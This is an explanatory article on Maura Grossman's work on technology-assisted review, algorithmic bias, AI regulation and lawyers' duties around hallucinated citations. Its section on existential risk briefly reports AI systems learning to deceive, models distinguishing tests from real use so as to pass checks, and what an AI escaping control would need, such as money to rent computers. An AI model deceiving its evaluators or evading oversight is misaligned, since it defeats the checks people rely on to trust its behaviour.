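# Maura Grossman's views on AI regulation, ethics and the legal profession

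## Grossman's career and her case for teaching law and computing together

Maura R. Grossman is a lawyer, a psychologist and a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. She also teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School and serves US courts as a special master, a neutral expert who handles technical disputes for a judge. In interviews, law review articles and courses, she has argued about how governments should regulate AI, what duties lawyers and judges have when they use it, and how deepfakes can harm courts and elections. Deepfakes are realistic audio, video or images that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Grossman wrote several of the law review articles with Paul W. Grimm, a retired US federal judge.

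### From psychology to document review

Before studying law, Grossman earned a doctorate in psychology and worked in hospitals and clinics in Brooklyn and the South Bronx. She was managing twelve mental health centres when she left for law school in her early thirties, as she recounts in Girl Power Talk's *Advocacy in Algorithms* (2025). She then spent 17 years at the New York law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, where her clients included Fortune 100 companies and major financial institutions, according to the Tennessee Bar Association's *Faculty Profile*. A mentor warned her that firms can always replace a generalist and suggested she look into the "electronic stuff".

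He meant electronic discovery. In a US civil suit, each side must hand over the relevant documents the other side requests, and once business moved to email, this could mean searching hundreds of thousands of messages. Grossman hired a tutor to teach her how computers work and started going to computer science conferences. She eventually met Gordon V. Cormack, a Waterloo computer scientist who specialised in spam filters. She realised that separating spam from real mail is similar to separating irrelevant documents from evidence.

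Both jobs suit machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. In the University of Waterloo's *Can we reach consensus on how AI will be used* (2021), Grossman uses pictures of puppies and kittens to explain supervised learning, the most common kind. People give the computer labelled pictures. It turns the features of each picture into a score, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weight of each feature to reduce the errors. It can then score unlabelled pictures. In deep learning, where the calculation runs through many layers, even the builders often cannot tell which features counted. Because a machine learning system relies entirely on its examples, gaps and prejudices in them carry over into its predictions.

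Technology-assisted review is software that learns from a lawyer's examples which documents in a large collection are relevant to a case. In the Waterloo version, a reviewer runs searches and marks the results as relevant or not. A learning program, which Cormack first developed to filter spam, uses those marks to give each remaining document a score that estimates how likely it is to be relevant. The reviewer reads the highest-scoring documents first, and the new marks train the program further. The team decides where to stop by estimating how many documents at each score are relevant.

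### The 2011 study

Lawyers at the time tended to see such tools as a cheap substitute for having people read everything. Grossman and Cormack (2011) tested that assumption in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, using data from the 2009 round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company. The organisers supplied a mock lawsuit and seven mock requests for documents. Two teams, one from Waterloo and one from the San Francisco firm H5, answered five of the requests between them.

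Grossman and Cormack used the graders the contest's organisers had recruited as the human side of the comparison. These were mostly law students for two of the five requests and lawyers from professional document-review companies for the other three. They read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, which Grossman and Cormack used to estimate how the graders would have done on the whole collection. When a team disputed a grader's decision, a senior lawyer settled it, and the corrected decisions became the answer key for both humans and software.

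Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. F1 combines the two as 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), which is closer to the lower figure. For example, 40% recall and 60% precision give an F1 of 48%. The table shows Grossman and Cormack's results, with the technology-assisted figure first in each pair.

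| Request | Team | Human reviewers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Waterloo | Law students | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% | 84.0% / 9.5% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | Waterloo | Law students | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% | 76.4% / 40.0% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | Professionals | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% | 76.9% / 16.7% |
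| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | Professionals | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% | 80.1% / 30.2% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | Waterloo | Professionals | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% | 82.8% / 83.7% |
| Average | | | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% | 80.0% / 36.0% |

The teams achieved these results by reading, on average, 1.9% of the collection. Their lead in precision and F1 was statistically significant (P < 0.001), but their lead in average recall was not.

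Relevant documents were so rare that reviewers could produce the 5% in the first row without being very careless. The published figures imply about 2,500 relevant documents for that request. Reviewers who find three quarters of those, and wrongly flag a little over 4% of everything else, end up with roughly 1,900 relevant documents and 36,000 irrelevant ones.

They were sometimes careless, though. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that the professionals had missed in two of the requests, and judged 65% of the misses to be plain error. One reviewer, looking for messages about destroying documents, passed over an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11am. Reasonable reviewers might differ on only 4% of the misses, although this was Grossman and Cormack's own judgment.

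The study has a more serious weakness in how its teams were chosen. Eleven took part in TREC 2009, and Grossman and Cormack picked the two they thought most likely to show that technology could beat manual review. One was Cormack's own, and the other, H5, relied on large numbers of very narrow search queries, so the evidence for software that learns from examples comes from Cormack's system alone. Other features of the design probably favoured the manual reviewers, who had more detailed guidance than the teams and a sample with a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection.

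The data show that two well-run processes beat ordinary manual review on overall accuracy for four of five requests and tied on the fifth, while requiring about a fiftieth of the reading. The result interested judges. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, cited the article in 2012 when he set out what a good review should achieve, in an opinion that Grossman and Cormack reproduce in *Selected Court Citations*. Grossman's later summary, that the research "proved that AI could outperform lawyers" at finding evidence, goes further than the data, because the comparison was with students and document reviewers working through a sample, and better recall remained unproven. Still, she came to AI as an advocate of its use in law, a position she reached by testing the tool and human reviewers against the same answer key.

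### Generative AI and hallucination

Much of her recent work concerns a different technology, generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The large language models behind chatbots also learn from examples, but they use vast quantities of text to learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Further training on people's ratings of the model's answers steers it towards useful replies. When a user asks a question, the model computes a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

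A hallucination is false output that a generative AI system presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Prediction easily produces such errors because legal citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, court reports and page number. A model trained on thousands of citations can put together a new one that fits both the pattern and the argument, but the prediction process doesn't check whether any court decided the case. Training can make hallucinations more likely if it rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Connecting the model to a legal database helps, but the model can still misstate what a real case decided. Technology-assisted review, by contrast, may miss an email or flag the wrong one, but it lists only emails that exist.

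### Her courses

Grossman told Girl Power Talk that when she joined Waterloo's computer science school, many of her new colleagues were not thinking about the privacy problems, bias or social harm their work might cause. She began teaching in response, and by 2021 she had a course, "Artificial Intelligence: Law, Ethics, and Policy", for graduate computing students at Waterloo and upper-year law students at Osgoode. The two groups met in joint seminars and worked on projects in mixed teams, according to the University of Waterloo profile *Maura R. Grossman*, which describes the course in the past tense. In 2021 she was also teaching the ethics workshop that Waterloo required for all students in its master's programmes in AI and data science.

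Her teaching with Daniel Brown, a Waterloo computer scientist, is better documented. In the winters of 2023 and 2024 they ran sections of CS 492, "Social Implications of Computing", on discrimination, privacy and surveillance. *CS 492* (Brown and Grossman, 2023) lists the twelve weekly classes planned for the first of these. The opening case studies included an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women and a Catholic official who resigned after location data from his phone leaked. Later weeks covered criminal justice and race, Indigenous people, women, sexual orientation and gender identity, disability, the right to privacy, and government surveillance around the world. Two weeks near the end dealt with possible fixes, one on the culture of the technology industry and of computing education, the other on law and self-regulation.

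The readings mixed journalism with research. Students read ProPublica's investigation of software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, then played an online game in which they tried to make such a system fairer than a judge. Brown and Grossman also assigned a study reporting that neural networks can detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, along with a rebuttal arguing that the algorithms may merely expose our stereotypes.

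The course had no exam. In 2023, students wrote about eleven weekly commentaries of around 1,000 words each, and the best six made up 45% of the grade. Class participation, in which students might have to defend positions they did not hold, counted for 20%. The other 35% came from a project in which groups of two to four students made something such as a website or chatbot. For the next year, Brown and Grossman cut the writing to 30%, raised the project to 50% and added a third hour to the class, partly for help with research and writing (*CS 492*, 2024).

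They also added a rule on generative AI, which the 2023 syllabus does not mention. Students could use it to improve their prose but not to create their arguments, and they had to disclose how they had used it. Under the rule, students who could not explain the arguments in their own essays had misused the tool and should start again. The rule fits Grossman's worry, which she has since voiced more strongly, that students who let AI do their thinking do not learn.

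The 2024 readings updated the legal material. Brown and Grossman's *Weekly class reading schedule* includes a primer on the European Union's AI Act and an article on New York City's restrictions on AI in hiring. Classes usually began with a news item, and the University of Waterloo's *CS 492* schedule for that winter includes items about bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot and cameras in vending machines on Waterloo's campus.

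Grossman teaches a parallel online seminar for law students at Osgoode Hall Law School. According to the school's undated listing, *Legal Values*, the seminar covers how AI systems work, how they can discriminate or invade privacy, and which legal, technical or social remedies might help. A reflective journal, participation in discussion and a group project each count for 30% of the grade, and the remaining 10% is added to whichever of the three the student did best.

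### Why teach them together

CS 492 and the Osgoode seminar teach similar material to computer science and law students separately. The joint course came closer to what Grossman argued for in her 2021 interview with the University of Waterloo, where she described a gap on both sides.

Grossman imagines a developer whose employer wants an AI system but whose training data are biased. The developer may see the bias as a problem for the data scientist who supplied the data, and see the job as building and optimising the algorithm. Yet the developer might be the only person who knows how the data were collected and cleaned, and so the only one able to address the bias. Law students go on to become the lawyers, officials and politicians who write the rules. If they do not understand the technology, they may propose rules that are too blunt or have unintended effects. Few people know both fields,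 so Grossman teaches law and computing together, and she would bring in other disciplines and viewpoints too.

The word "only" is too strong for Grossman's own computing example, because if a data scientist supplied the data, at least two people know something about them. A weaker version of her point still holds. When several people share responsibility, it can easily happen that none of them takes it, and a developer who has learned to ask where data came from is one more person who might catch the problem. In late 2025 Grossman was still meeting students who thought their task was to make systems faster or more efficient, whatever the data contained. She replied that "if you build it, the bias becomes your problem too".

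Grossman bases both halves of her argument on what she has seen as a teacher and a lawyer. Her observations are good evidence that each profession lacks something the other has, but they don't show whether a shared seminar supplies it, or does so better than two separate ones.

### Compulsory ethics training and its limits

Grossman argued in Gulan Media's *Professor Maura R. Grossman* (2024) that ethics training should be required for all computer and data scientists. Waterloo's workshop for master's students was already mandatory. A requirement would reach the students she complains about, who think bias is someone else's job and are unlikely to choose a course about it.

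It is harder to establish whether such training changes what people build, and the CS 492 syllabuses cannot settle the question. The course aims to teach students to describe how computing systems discriminate, explain techniques for reducing bias and why these might fail, and reason with colleagues about the consequences of new technology. Essays and projects can test those skills, but not whether a graduate will fix a dataset three years later when doing so would delay a product. Brown and Grossman also gave their students reason to doubt the training's effect by including in the 2023 readings an article by J. Dai on the limits and potential of teaching technology ethics.

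Grossman herself told Gulan Media that training is not enough without proper incentives for good behaviour. Big technology companies, she said, have fired their ethics groups, either because they disliked the recommendations or to cut costs. Many treat fines under European privacy law as a cost of doing business, and the public goes on using services that violate its privacy. She named no companies, but her objection is strong. The developer in her biased-data example may know exactly what is wrong and still have a manager who wants the system shipped. If companies dismiss whole teams whose job is to raise such problems, one engineer trained in ethics has little protection. Grossman concluded that voluntary guidelines had not kept the industry in check, and that the public needed regulation and government agencies with expertise in AI.

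## Bias, transparency and the regulation of high-stakes AI

The kind of agency Grossman wants would need to know how bias gets into AI systems. In 2021 she told the University of Waterloo that bias can come from the training data, the choice and weighting of features, the developer's sense of what matters, and the way people interpret the output. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) covers much the same sources of bias for lawyers and judges.

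### Where bias enters

Grossman's simplest example of bias is a program that detects skin cancer. If most of the training data came from white men, it will predict poorly for Black women. Facial recognition has the same fault. Detroit police used it to compare a grainy still from a shop's security video with 49 million photographs, and its mistaken match led them to arrest a Black man on his front lawn for a theft he had not committed. Grimm and colleagues cite findings that such systems wrongly match African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

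More data will not always help, because software trained on a complete record of an unfair practice will still reproduce that practice. Arrest records reflect where police look for crime as well as where it happens. Software trained on them sends officers back to the same streets, where they make more arrests that then become training data.

Features can also introduce bias. A system might predict how good an employee will be from past promotions, raises and highest salary. Employers have not given these out evenly by race and sex, so the prediction repeats the disparity. Removing race from the inputs doesn't fix this, because a US zip code often reveals it. Arrests for drug possession often do too, and COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, includes questions about them. Yet according to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, vendors of hiring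 software typically avoid treating groups differently just by keeping race and gender out of the inputs.

What a system predicts matters as much as its inputs. One health-care program used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less. As a result, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

A developer's outlook can cause harm even when the developer means none. A city might schedule road repairs based on the potholes that residents report by phone or online. If the developers forget about people without phones or computers, and about undocumented residents who avoid public agencies, wealthier districts will get smoother roads. Grimm and colleagues add that lawyers and ethicists tend to become involved, if at all, after such choices are hard to change.

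The last source of bias is the person reading the result. Automation bias leads people to trust a machine over other evidence, as three tourists in Australia did when they followed their GPS into Moreton Bay. Confirmation bias leads them to favour whatever fits their existing beliefs. People can also trust algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that forecasters tend to prefer a human prediction even after watching an algorithm repeatedly do better. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

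In *Artificial Justice*, a panel discussion that Grimm chaired and Judicature International published, Grossman raised a further problem for criminal courts. A risk score is based on group averages, but a judge has to sentence one person, who may differ from the group. A judge who draws on experience also generalises from earlier defendants, but a defendant can challenge a judge's stated reasons more easily than a score.

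### Questions for a hiring tool

Grossman applied this to hiring in an interview with Halloran (2024), *Navigating a Shifting Landscape*. An algorithm puts an applicant in the bottom quartile, she doesn't get the job, and she sues. If she is a woman of colour and the training data came mainly from white men, the score is probably inaccurate for her. Grossman would ask:

- How does the tool work, and are there standards for operating it?
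- What data did the developers train it on, and do those data represent the people it judges?
- Has anyone tested it, and what is its error rate?
- Have independent experts reviewed it, and do others in the industry use it?
- Is it valid and reliable?
- Is it biased against any protected group?

A tool is valid if it measures or predicts what it is supposed to, and reliable if it gives consistent results under similar circumstances. For example, a tool that ranked job applicants by height would be highly reliable but invalid for most jobs.

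Asking for a tool's overall error rate is not enough, because that figure can hide differences between groups. ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, which Grimm and colleagues summarise, followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.85% of Black defendants high risk, compared with 23.45% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.72% of white defendants low risk, compared with 27.99% of Black defendants. The company first defended COMPAS by saying that its error rate was the same for both groups.

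### What counts as fair

Grossman told Waterloo that it is very difficult to train an algorithm to be fair if people cannot agree on what fairness is. One person may want the algorithm to treat everyone equally, while another wants it to make up for past inequities.

Suppose an employer has 80 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A single cut-off on the employer's test admits 50 people from A and 30 from B. To admit equal shares, the employer would take 40 from each group, passing over 10 people in A who scored above the cut-off and taking 10 in B who scored below it.

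Brookings describes a rule of thumb in US employment law under which a procedure has a disparate impact if it accepts one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. Here the rates are 50% for A and 30% for B, a ratio of 60%. Taking 44 from A and 36 from B would satisfy the rule, but the employer can't lower the cut-off just for B, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex. The employer can defend the test by showing that it serves a justified business purpose, but may still lose if another test would serve that purpose with less disparity.

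The argument about fairness is therefore also about validity. If the test underrates people in group B, as one built on past promotions might, some people below the cutoff are better candidates than some above it. A more valid test would then narrow the gap without a quota.

Risk scores raise a harder problem because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, even when a tool works equally well for different groups by some measures. The table shows a second invented example.

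| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Correct labels | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Reoffenders the tool catches | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders it labels high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label. The developer can equalise the rate of these false alarms, but only by making one of the other two measures unequal. Grossman told the panel that equalising COMPAS's errors would make it less accurate, and asked whether anyone wants a developer to make that decision behind the scenes.

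Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels who also sat on the panel, saw the lack of a single definition as a strength. She said that fairness means different things in different laws, and that computer scientists should not expect lawyers to give them a single formula. Her reply weakens the idea that society must agree on a definition before anyone can build a fair system. The 80% rule has guided hiring for decades without such agreement. But each use does require someone accountable to choose the definition openly, and Grossman's worry about the developer supports the same conclusion.

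### Testing or explanation

In 2021 Grossman thought that thorough testing might often make an explanation unnecessary. Doctors prescribe drugs whose biochemical mechanism may be unknown, as long as clinical trials have shown them to be safe and effective. If a more opaque algorithm is also more accurate, people have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for one they can understand. She put accuracy first for finding tumours, but said that explanation perhaps matters more for sentencing.

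That same year, Grossman and her co-authors pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration makes companies test a drug before they sell it, but nobody has to evaluate an algorithm before a party offers its output in court. She also wants testing to continue after approval. In *The Ethics of AI*, Quartararo quotes her asking for validation and close monitoring of medical AI, with a doctor confirming the machine's first reading of a scan.

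By 2024 she had moved towards testing for courts as well. In Judicature's *AI in the Courts* (2024), she and Grimm wrote that it may be more useful to think of "explainability" as the ability to show that a system is valid, reliable and fair, rather than as a description of its inner workings. They added that whoever relies on the system must prove all three, and that the other side must get enough information to challenge the proof.

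Grimm and Grossman thought the Wisconsin Supreme Court had failed to protect that right in *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to eleven years after seeing a COMPAS score that rated him high risk. The developer kept its method secret, but the court found no violation of due process, partly because the score was only one factor. They objected that a judge cannot know how much weight to give a score that the defendant had no chance to test. They would have let Loomis examine the program under a protective order limiting who could see the trade secret.

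Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the court decided *Loomis* correctly. But he points out that COMPAS was a black box only because its owner claimed secrecy, and that courts could require disclosure in their contracts when they buy such tools. This matters for Grossman's trade-off because revealing a formula does not make it less accurate.

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged the trade-off itself. She argued that with structured data, such as ages and criminal records, models that people can read often perform about as well as opaque ones. One of her examples, a model based on the Broward County data, predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its accuracy is similar to that of COMPAS, and a defendant can check the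 result by hand. *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), from Duke's Wilson Center for Science and Justice, goes further and argues that requiring transparency in criminal justice would not reduce performance.

Medical images are a harder test of whether a readable system can be accurate. In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues described a system for reading mammograms that shows which earlier cases a lesion resembles. It identified the clinical features studied at least as accurately as the comparison methods. This suggests that accuracy and explanation need not conflict even in Grossman's own example, though one system does not prove that every tumour detector could be readable. For sentencing, the evidence is strong enough that a court should ask why anyone needs an opaque tool. A readable tool can still be unfair. Rudin's rules, for example, count prior offences, which partly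 reflect where police patrol.

Hildebrandt called the trade-off false for a different reason: people who cannot interpret a model have to take its accuracy on trust. She cited Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's review of machine learning studies with data leakage, where the data already contain the answer the model is supposed to predict. A model built on such data can pass its tests and still fail in use. The independent testing that Grossman demands would reduce that danger, but the testers would need to see the data and know how the developers used them.

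### From soft law to regulation

In a 2021 interview, Grossman described the existing rules for AI without calling for new ones. Most were soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and voluntary standards that no court or regulator can enforce. She counted thousands of them and saw fair agreement that AI should be valid, reliable, somewhat transparent and free of harmful bias. The most comprehensive attempt at binding law was the European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021, which sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, required risk assessments and records for high-risk systems, and required little more than disclosure for simple chatbots.

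Grossman was already sceptical of the guidelines. Grimm and colleagues called them admirable that year but thought many were impossible to put into practice. Grossman called for regulation and expert agencies later, in the Gulan Media interview. The page is dated 9 August 2024, which is probably the day someone saved it. The interview is probably older, because Grossman speaks of the AI Act as not yet in effect, and the Act entered into force on 1 August, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

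Grossman wanted regulation but did not advocate broad bans. Hildebrandt told the panel that behavioural profiling should be illegal, with some exceptions, whereas Grossman preferred to weigh the risk of a wrong decision against the benefit of the tool. Coglianese asks for a similar comparison, using the human process that AI would replace as the baseline. He and Grossman differ mainly on what to do while the evidence is missing. She and Grimm would keep an AI tool out of the justice system until its proponent has proved that it works.

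### Obstacles to regulation

Grossman told Gulan Media that technology moves so fast that laws are out of date before they take effect. The AI Act supports her point. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Act's first draft. The duties for high-risk AI in employment, credit and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027. So as of December 2026, the EU's main rules for something like her hiring tool do not yet apply.

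Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The national strategy, AI for All, promises responsible governance, according to *Insight on Canadian priorities* (2026) from SSHRC, a federal research council, but a strategy creates no enforceable duties. In the US, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it the following year. Lawmakers can be quicker when the harm is specific. After a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, the EU's Digital Omnibus banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

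She also said that no country feels safe regulating while its rivals may build more powerful models. She thought the problem seemed unsolvable without some agreement on what is off limits. That was too pessimistic, since the EU and several US states legislated anyway. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits AI intended to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The two states in effect define fairness differently. Still, rivalry does put pressure on regulators. In December 2025, President Trump invoked a race with adversaries when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

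Her complaint that big technology companies absorb privacy fines is harder to dismiss. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act allows up to 7% for prohibited uses, but only 3% for most breaches of the high-risk rules. If 4% does not deter a company, 3% is unlikely to. However, regulators can also order a system off the market, which is harder to budget for than a fine. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. That office is close to the expert agency Grossman asked for.

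Strict rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because startups cannot afford to comply. Legislators have responded with concessions. The Omnibus eases requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and Colorado's law as first passed exempted some small employers from part of its duties. The drawback is that a small employer's tool can be just as biased as a large one's.

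The 2021 article describes how laws that stop developers from collecting data about race or other protected traits can make it impossible to see that a tool fails one group. The EU has now addressed this problem in the Omnibus, which, according to Orrick, extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### Present harms and existential risk

Grossman thinks deepfakes may be the greatest threat from recent AI. She also puts bias, surveillance by companies and authoritarian governments, and job losses ahead of the risk that AI could destroy humanity, because people are already suffering from bias and surveillance and she thinks job losses could be serious. In late 2025 she told Girl Power Talk that an image generator might show middle-aged white men when asked for four lawyers and young Black men when asked for four felons.

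She also objects to what she calls "data colonialism". People in the Global South, she said, earned "mere pennies an hour" reviewing violent and abusive material to help train tools like ChatGPT, while the profits went to Silicon Valley. This exaggerates how low the pay was. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that Kenyan workers on an OpenAI project took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Her argument does not depend on the lower figure, since the work was distressing and the workers earned little compared with the industry's profits.

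Her case against giving priority to existential risk is weaker. In 2024 she and Grimm thought such a risk possible only if AI had a permanent energy source, could copy itself, had unlimited money, or controlled lethal weapons without human involvement. The condition about money is too demanding, since a system trying to escape control would need only enough to rent computers. Grossman also told Gulan Media that lethal autonomous weapons were already proliferating, so by her own account the world was moving towards the last condition.

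In December 2025 she said she found recent reports of AI systems learning to deceive "deeply unsettling", but she put present harms first. Others give catastrophic risks more weight. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control over AI as a major risk, along with misuse and effects on jobs. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. That is a problem for preventing present harms too, because a model that behaves better under test could pass the checks Grossman wants for hiring and sentencing tools.

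## What lawyers and judges owe when they use AI

Grossman wants new law for AI that scores job applicants and defendants, but she has argued that the existing rules mostly suffice for lawyers who use AI in their own work. She took that position after *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. One of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases to oppose a motion to dismiss, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. Six of the cases ChatGPT supplied did not exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

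Within days of the first news reports, and before Castel had ruled, some other judges issued standing orders, which are individual judges' rules for everyone who appears in their courts. Two Canadian courts soon issued their own directions. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), by Grossman, Grimm and Brown, quotes the examples in the table.

| Judge or court | Date in 2023 | Use of AI covered | What the filer must do |
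|---|---|---|---|
| Brantley Starr, Texas | 30 May | Generative AI in any filing | Certify at the outset that no filing will contain AI text, or that a person will check it against print reports or traditional databases |
| Michael Baylson, Pennsylvania | 6 June | Any AI | Disclose the use and certify that every citation is accurate |
| Gabriel Fuentes, Illinois | 8 June | Generative AI for research or drafting | Name the tool and explain its use |
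| Stephen Vaden, Court of International Trade | 8 June | Text drafted with generative AI | Identify the program and the passages, and certify that no confidential business information leaked |
| Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | 23 June | Any AI | Explain its use |
| Supreme Court of Yukon | 26 June | Any AI for research or submissions | Name the tool and its purpose |

### The case against separate orders

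Grossman, Grimm and Brown start with Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a court paper, lawyer or not, certifies three main things after a reasonable inquiry: that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that the paper has no improper purpose such as delay. Someone who copies citations from a chatbot without looking them up has not made a reasonable inquiry. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, but anyone who signs discovery papers makes a similar certification under Rule 26(g). Judges can punish a breach of either rule.

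Lawyers also answer to the bodies that license them, and almost all US states follow or draw on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology (comment 8). Rule 3.3 forbids false statements of fact or law to a court, even if a chatbot wrote them. Rule 1.6 protects client information, so a lawyer may not type it into a public chatbot without the client's informed consent. A lawyer who seriously violates these rules can lose the licence to practise. Grossman, Grimm and Brown doubted that a judge's own order could deter anyone who was not deterred by these penalties.

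They also thought the orders did harm. Baylson's order covers all AI, so a lawyer might have to report using Grammarly or the natural-language search in a legal database. Explaining how a lawyer used a tool can reveal legally protected strategy. Lawyers with cases before several judges have to find and follow a different rule for each, or risk sanctions. Lawyers, who tend to be cautious, may avoid tools that would save clients money.

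They wrote that a court that wants a rule should adopt one for all its judges, after publishing a draft and inviting comment. Public comment would expose vague definitions and side effects. Courts could also post public notices explaining the duty to check citations and the penalties for failing to. They had no objection to requiring people who represent themselves to disclose help from AI. Some ethics bodies already require disclosure when a lawyer helps such a person draft a filing behind the scenes.

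Grossman and her coauthors were right that the orders mostly repeat existing duties, but repetition can still be useful. In his order, Starr told people at the start of a case to check AI text, whereas Rule 11 does not mention chatbots. The exception Grossman and her coauthors made for self-represented litigants is harder to defend. They objected that the orders could discourage people without lawyers from using AI, then accepted disclosure requirements for those same people. The Model Rules do not bind nonlawyers, which is a reason to treat the two groups differently. But a public notice would warn self-represented litigants without marking their filings as suspect.

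### Whether sanctions deter

Grossman, Grimm and Brown also called the existing rules an adequate deterrent. The best data for testing that claim come from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, who keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

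Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in the October version, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Charlotin's quarterly totals for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools, and told Robert that there are not many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. The totals for the latest quarters will probably also rise as more decisions are found.

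Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, so the number of cases could rise while the error rate fell. Still, with several hundred cases involving lawyers in a year, it is hard to believe that deterrence is adequate. The cases don't show that the standing orders work either, and Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite such orders, ethics opinions and training.

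One reason may be that penalties are usually small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases, and the median was $3,000. Another possible reason is that the threat of a penalty works best on people who know they are taking a risk, and a lawyer who trusts a tool may not realize there is one.

Some recent penalties are much heavier. A federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay about $110,000 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised. That month a Mississippi federal judge found hallucinated cases in both sides'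 filings and barred a lawyer on each side from appearing in the district for two years, according to Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*.

Canadian courts have also imposed penalties. In 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ordered a lawyer, Chong Ke, to pay costs personally after she cited two invented cases in a family dispute. In 2025 a Quebec judge fined a self-represented man C$5,000. Other courts have been more lenient. Charlotin lists a Federal Court case from April 2026 in which a self-represented litigant received only a warning.

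### Disclosure or verification

A uniform disclosure rule would remove the inconsistency Grossman, Grimm and Brown criticized. Judges and opponents would also know which filings to check. Software is poor at identifying AI-written filings. In tests described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings.

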